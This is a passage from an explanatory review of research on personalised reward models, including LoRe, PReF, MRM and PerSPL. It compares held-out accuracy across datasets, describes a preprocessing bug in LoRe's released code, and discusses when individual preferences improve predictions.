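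Changing the dataset affected accuracy far more. In a separate fit, population weights from Community Alignment predicted held-out choices in that dataset with 70.5 per cent accuracy, while weights from PRISM predicted them with 59.8 per cent accuracy, less than the original reward model. The datasets contain different prompts and answers as well as different people, so this doesn't show that the two populations have different tastes.

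### Could the method have missed real differences?

Eldagla and colleagues' method recovered the individual preferences they had built into simulated users. In the simulation described earlier, where at least two users disagreed on 37 per cent of the distinct pairs, a user's own weights predicted 91 per cent of held-out choices, compared with 52 per cent for one shared direction. Over four runs, a user's own weights were also more accurate than another user's, by an average of 40 percentage points.

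The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data. They picked a direction in the space of the 4,096 numbers, removed users' existing preferences along it, and made half of the users favour one end and half the other. With 15 pairs per user, personal weights then reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 57 per cent for shared weights. Without the artificial preference, personal weights scored 54 per cent and shared weights 57. So having few pairs per person does not by itself prevent the method from finding a preference.

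However, the planted taste was very strong. Even the weaker version shifted each pair by half the typical distance between two answers. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions normally accounts for about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted difference was about 32 times its natural size. A method that detects a taste this strong could still miss a mild one.

Both controls also planted tastes that the frozen reward model's features could express. Skywork was trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found in simulation that features learned without distinguishing between raters were of little use for adapting to individuals. If Skywork's features leave out something that people disagree about, no weights on them can recover it. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one reward model and two datasets, that PRISM has few pairs per person, and that real preferences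 may be weaker or encoded differently. Their result is strong evidence against a large, easily learned personal component in Skywork's features, but much weaker evidence about whether people's tastes differ.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

Bose and colleagues (2025) reported that LoRe predicted 71.0 per cent of choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5 per cent for a shared model. When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found an error in how it prepared the data. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list. Before passing the answers to the reward model, the software converted each list to text, including its brackets, quotation marks and commas. A model could therefore identify the rejected answer by its punctuation, including in the held-out pairs.

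With this error, accuracy was about 98 per cent. It fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the original reward model, after Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers in the same way. They also corrected the code for the part of LoRe's training that keeps its features close to the direction the original reward model uses to score answers. Instead of that direction, the code had loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer.

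It is less clear how much this affected the published result. Eldagla and colleagues report that, in private correspondence, the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy in accuracy to the preprocessing. But the paper's figure was 71 per cent, far below 98, and a shared model trained on the same files should also have learned to spot the brackets. LoRe was equally accurate, at 71.0 per cent, for people in the training data and for new people, who had supplied fewer than four examples each on average. This suggests that its gain didn't come from learning individual tastes, since four examples are very few for that, while a cue that works for everybody would help both groups equally.

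There is no sign in later results that the error spread. Cai and colleagues used the same general setup on PRISM, but LoRe's accuracy was only about 63 per cent, which would be very hard to explain if the brackets had still marked the rejected answers. Xu and colleagues tested LoRe on other datasets, and PReF's version of PRISM has its own answers and simulated choices.

### A weak shared model makes personal weights look good

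Three studies have tested LoRe on Reddit TLDR, all using 150 choices from each of 20 people for training and 50 from each of 20 new people for adaptation. The table gives accuracy for the new people, in per cent.

| Model | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| shared model | 64.3 | 68.2 | 65.2 |
| LoRe | 66.7 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| MRM (learned starting point) | – | 69.5 | 69.6 |
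| PerSPL (extra unlabelled answers) | – | – | 70.3 |

Personal models are more accurate than the shared model in every column, but the shared model's accuracy varies by 3.9 points between studies. The shared model of Cai and colleagues is more accurate than LoRe in the other two columns. The random splits and some of the underlying reward models differ, so comparisons across columns are rough. Still, how researchers fit the shared model seems to matter at least as much as whether they personalise it.

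This is not surprising, because the shared model has 4,096 weights and only 3,000 training choices, so some set of weights will usually fit every choice perfectly. Its accuracy on new choices depends on the penalty or on when training stops. On HelpSteer2, Xu and colleagues' shared model did worse than the reward model it started from, which suggests overfitting. Personal models can overfit too. On Community Alignment, LoRe fitted 99.5 per cent of its training choices but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones.

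Training settings alone can produce a gain as large as those in the table. Without its unlabelled answers and its penalty on each pair's average score, PerSPL has the same form as LoRe and learns from the same choices, but it scored 69.6 per cent on Reddit TLDR, compared with 67.7 for LoRe. Adding the penalty raised this to 70.3, and adding the unlabelled answers as well did not improve accuracy further for new people. On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL beat the shared model by 2.9 points for new people, but only PerSPL was trained with the unlabelled answers. That test also has only 571 comparisons, so each model's accuracy is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

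MRM provides the best evidence of a small gain from per-user weights on PRISM. It beat the shared model by 0.5 points when both used the same underlying reward model, while training a shared model on PRISM choices raised accuracy by 4.9 points. MRM's main results compare it only with shared models and other methods, so they don't show whether another user's weights would have predicted a person's choices as well.

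Cai and colleagues also report that MRM was right only 37.9 per cent of the time for the tenth of new PRISM users it predicted worst. Chance could explain this result even if these users don't have unusual tastes. If every person had ten test pairs and the model had the same 64.9 per cent chance of being right for everyone, the worst tenth would still have an accuracy of about 37 per cent.

### PReF's 28 volunteers

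Held-out accuracy only indirectly measures what users care about, whether the personalised answers are better. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with 28 volunteers, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. PReF learned their weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's standard response and the other was a revision chosen to suit the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57.4 to 76.6).

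To make the personalised answers, GPT-4o rewrote its standard response in many styles, such as formal and engaging, and PReF picked the version that scored highest under the volunteer's weights. The features came from simulated users, so the only human data the method needed was 15 comparisons per volunteer.

The study shows that the volunteers liked the revised answers, but it didn't compare a volunteer's own weights with shared weights or another volunteer's. Rewriting may have improved the answers for everybody. The volunteers may also have had similar tastes, in which case answers based on one set of weights for all of them could have been preferred just as often. Some volunteers preferred the personalised answer almost every time while others were close to indifferent, but this doesn't show that their tastes differed, because people can hold the same taste more or less strongly.

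In the human test of Bayesian Pairwise Merging, the judge compared models built for two user roles, both played by the same researcher.

### Which research proposals do scientists prefer?

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher compared 15 pairs of research proposals for fitting and 10 for testing. A language model rated every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. The method starts from population weights, adds a personal deviation, and may add personal rules that apply only to certain kinds of proposal.

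The study counts a prediction as correct only if it stays the same when the two proposals swap places, and gives more weight to choices the researcher was confident about. The maximum score is 1.

| Model | Seven real researchers | Simulated, from publication histories | Simulated, with planted trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| population weights and rules | 0.680 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| plus personal weights | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.606 |
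| plus personal rules | 0.693 | 0.588 | 0.593 |

Personal weights helped with both kinds of simulated researcher but not with the real ones. Personal rules raised the real researchers' score by 0.014, equivalent to getting about one more of the 70 test pairs right. The complete method also beat LoRe (0.595), VPL (0.629) and several prompting methods, but its population part alone beat them too.

The shared model's weights in this study came from the verdicts of three language models, not from averaging other researchers' preferences. The language models had also seen how the research turned out and how other scientists received it. With random weights instead of the shared ones, and no training on later evidence, adapting to each person's 15 choices still gave a score of 0.670. A person's own choices may therefore be about as informative as the shared weights, although combining the two improved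 the score little. With a smaller language model, the starting score was only 0.538, and 15 choices raised it to 0.613. Differences of this size amount to only a few pairs.

Fan and colleagues did find disagreement between two researchers who judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five. The population model predicted 11 of their 20 choices correctly, personal weights predicted 10, and the complete method predicted 14. All of the improvement was for one of the two researchers. A perfect shared model would have predicted 15, getting both choices right on the five pairs where they agreed and one right on each of the other five. Fan and colleagues picked these two people as an illustration, so their disagreement may not be typical.

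In another test, 20 researchers from several fields explored proposals that two systems had ranked. One system used the person's learned taste, and the other was a language model that had read the person's history. When the rankings differed and the person engaged more with one proposal, it was the one favoured by the learned taste 68 per cent of the time. Like PReF's study, this test compared two complete systems and had no arm with shared or swapped weights.

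### Why individual tastes may matter more in some domains

Personal weights can help only on pairs that divide people. In the previous section's example, where people split almost evenly and followed their own leaning 80 per cent of the time, knowing each person's leaning raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Perfect personal weights would therefore raise overall accuracy by about 15 points if half of all pairs divided people this way, and by about 1.5 points if one pair in twenty did.

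Rare disagreement also makes the weights harder to learn. Out of 20 random comparisons, ten would concern a contested feature in the first case but only one in the second. When disagreement is rare, fitting weights to a few answers could easily make predictions worse, as the results for new Community Alignment users suggest.

General chat probably resembles the second case. Two answers to the same question often differ in correctness, clarity or completeness, and most people want more of each. On Chatbot Arena, an off-the-shelf reward model with no information about the users predicted more than three quarters of their choices. The prompts also cover so many subjects that a feature that divides people in one conversation may be irrelevant in the next. PRISM's questions about values should produce more disagreement over which answer is better, but not if both answers take the same cautious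 position.

The kidney studies are closer to the first case, because the patients were described by a few attributes that often favoured different choices, and participants who disagreed with one another about a pair usually repeated their own answers when asked again. But Cousins and colleagues fitted every model to one person at a time, so their accuracies of around 90 per cent don't show how much worse shared weights would have been.

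Using only a few features doesn't guarantee that personal weights will improve predictions. The quantum researchers' proposals were described by only six features, and at least two of the researchers disagreed sharply, but personal weights still didn't predict their choices better. Two possible reasons are that fifteen comparisons are few for estimating six weights, and that a language model's ratings of novelty or depth may differ from the researchers' own.

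We can't tell from average preferences which case applies. In Community Alignment, predicting choices from word count alone was right only 50.8 per cent of the time across 66,540 held-out pairs. That would happen if nobody cared about length, or if half of the people were like Ana and half like Ben. Estimating one word-count weight per person would tell us which is true, and would take far fewer answers than estimating weights on thousands of learned numbers.
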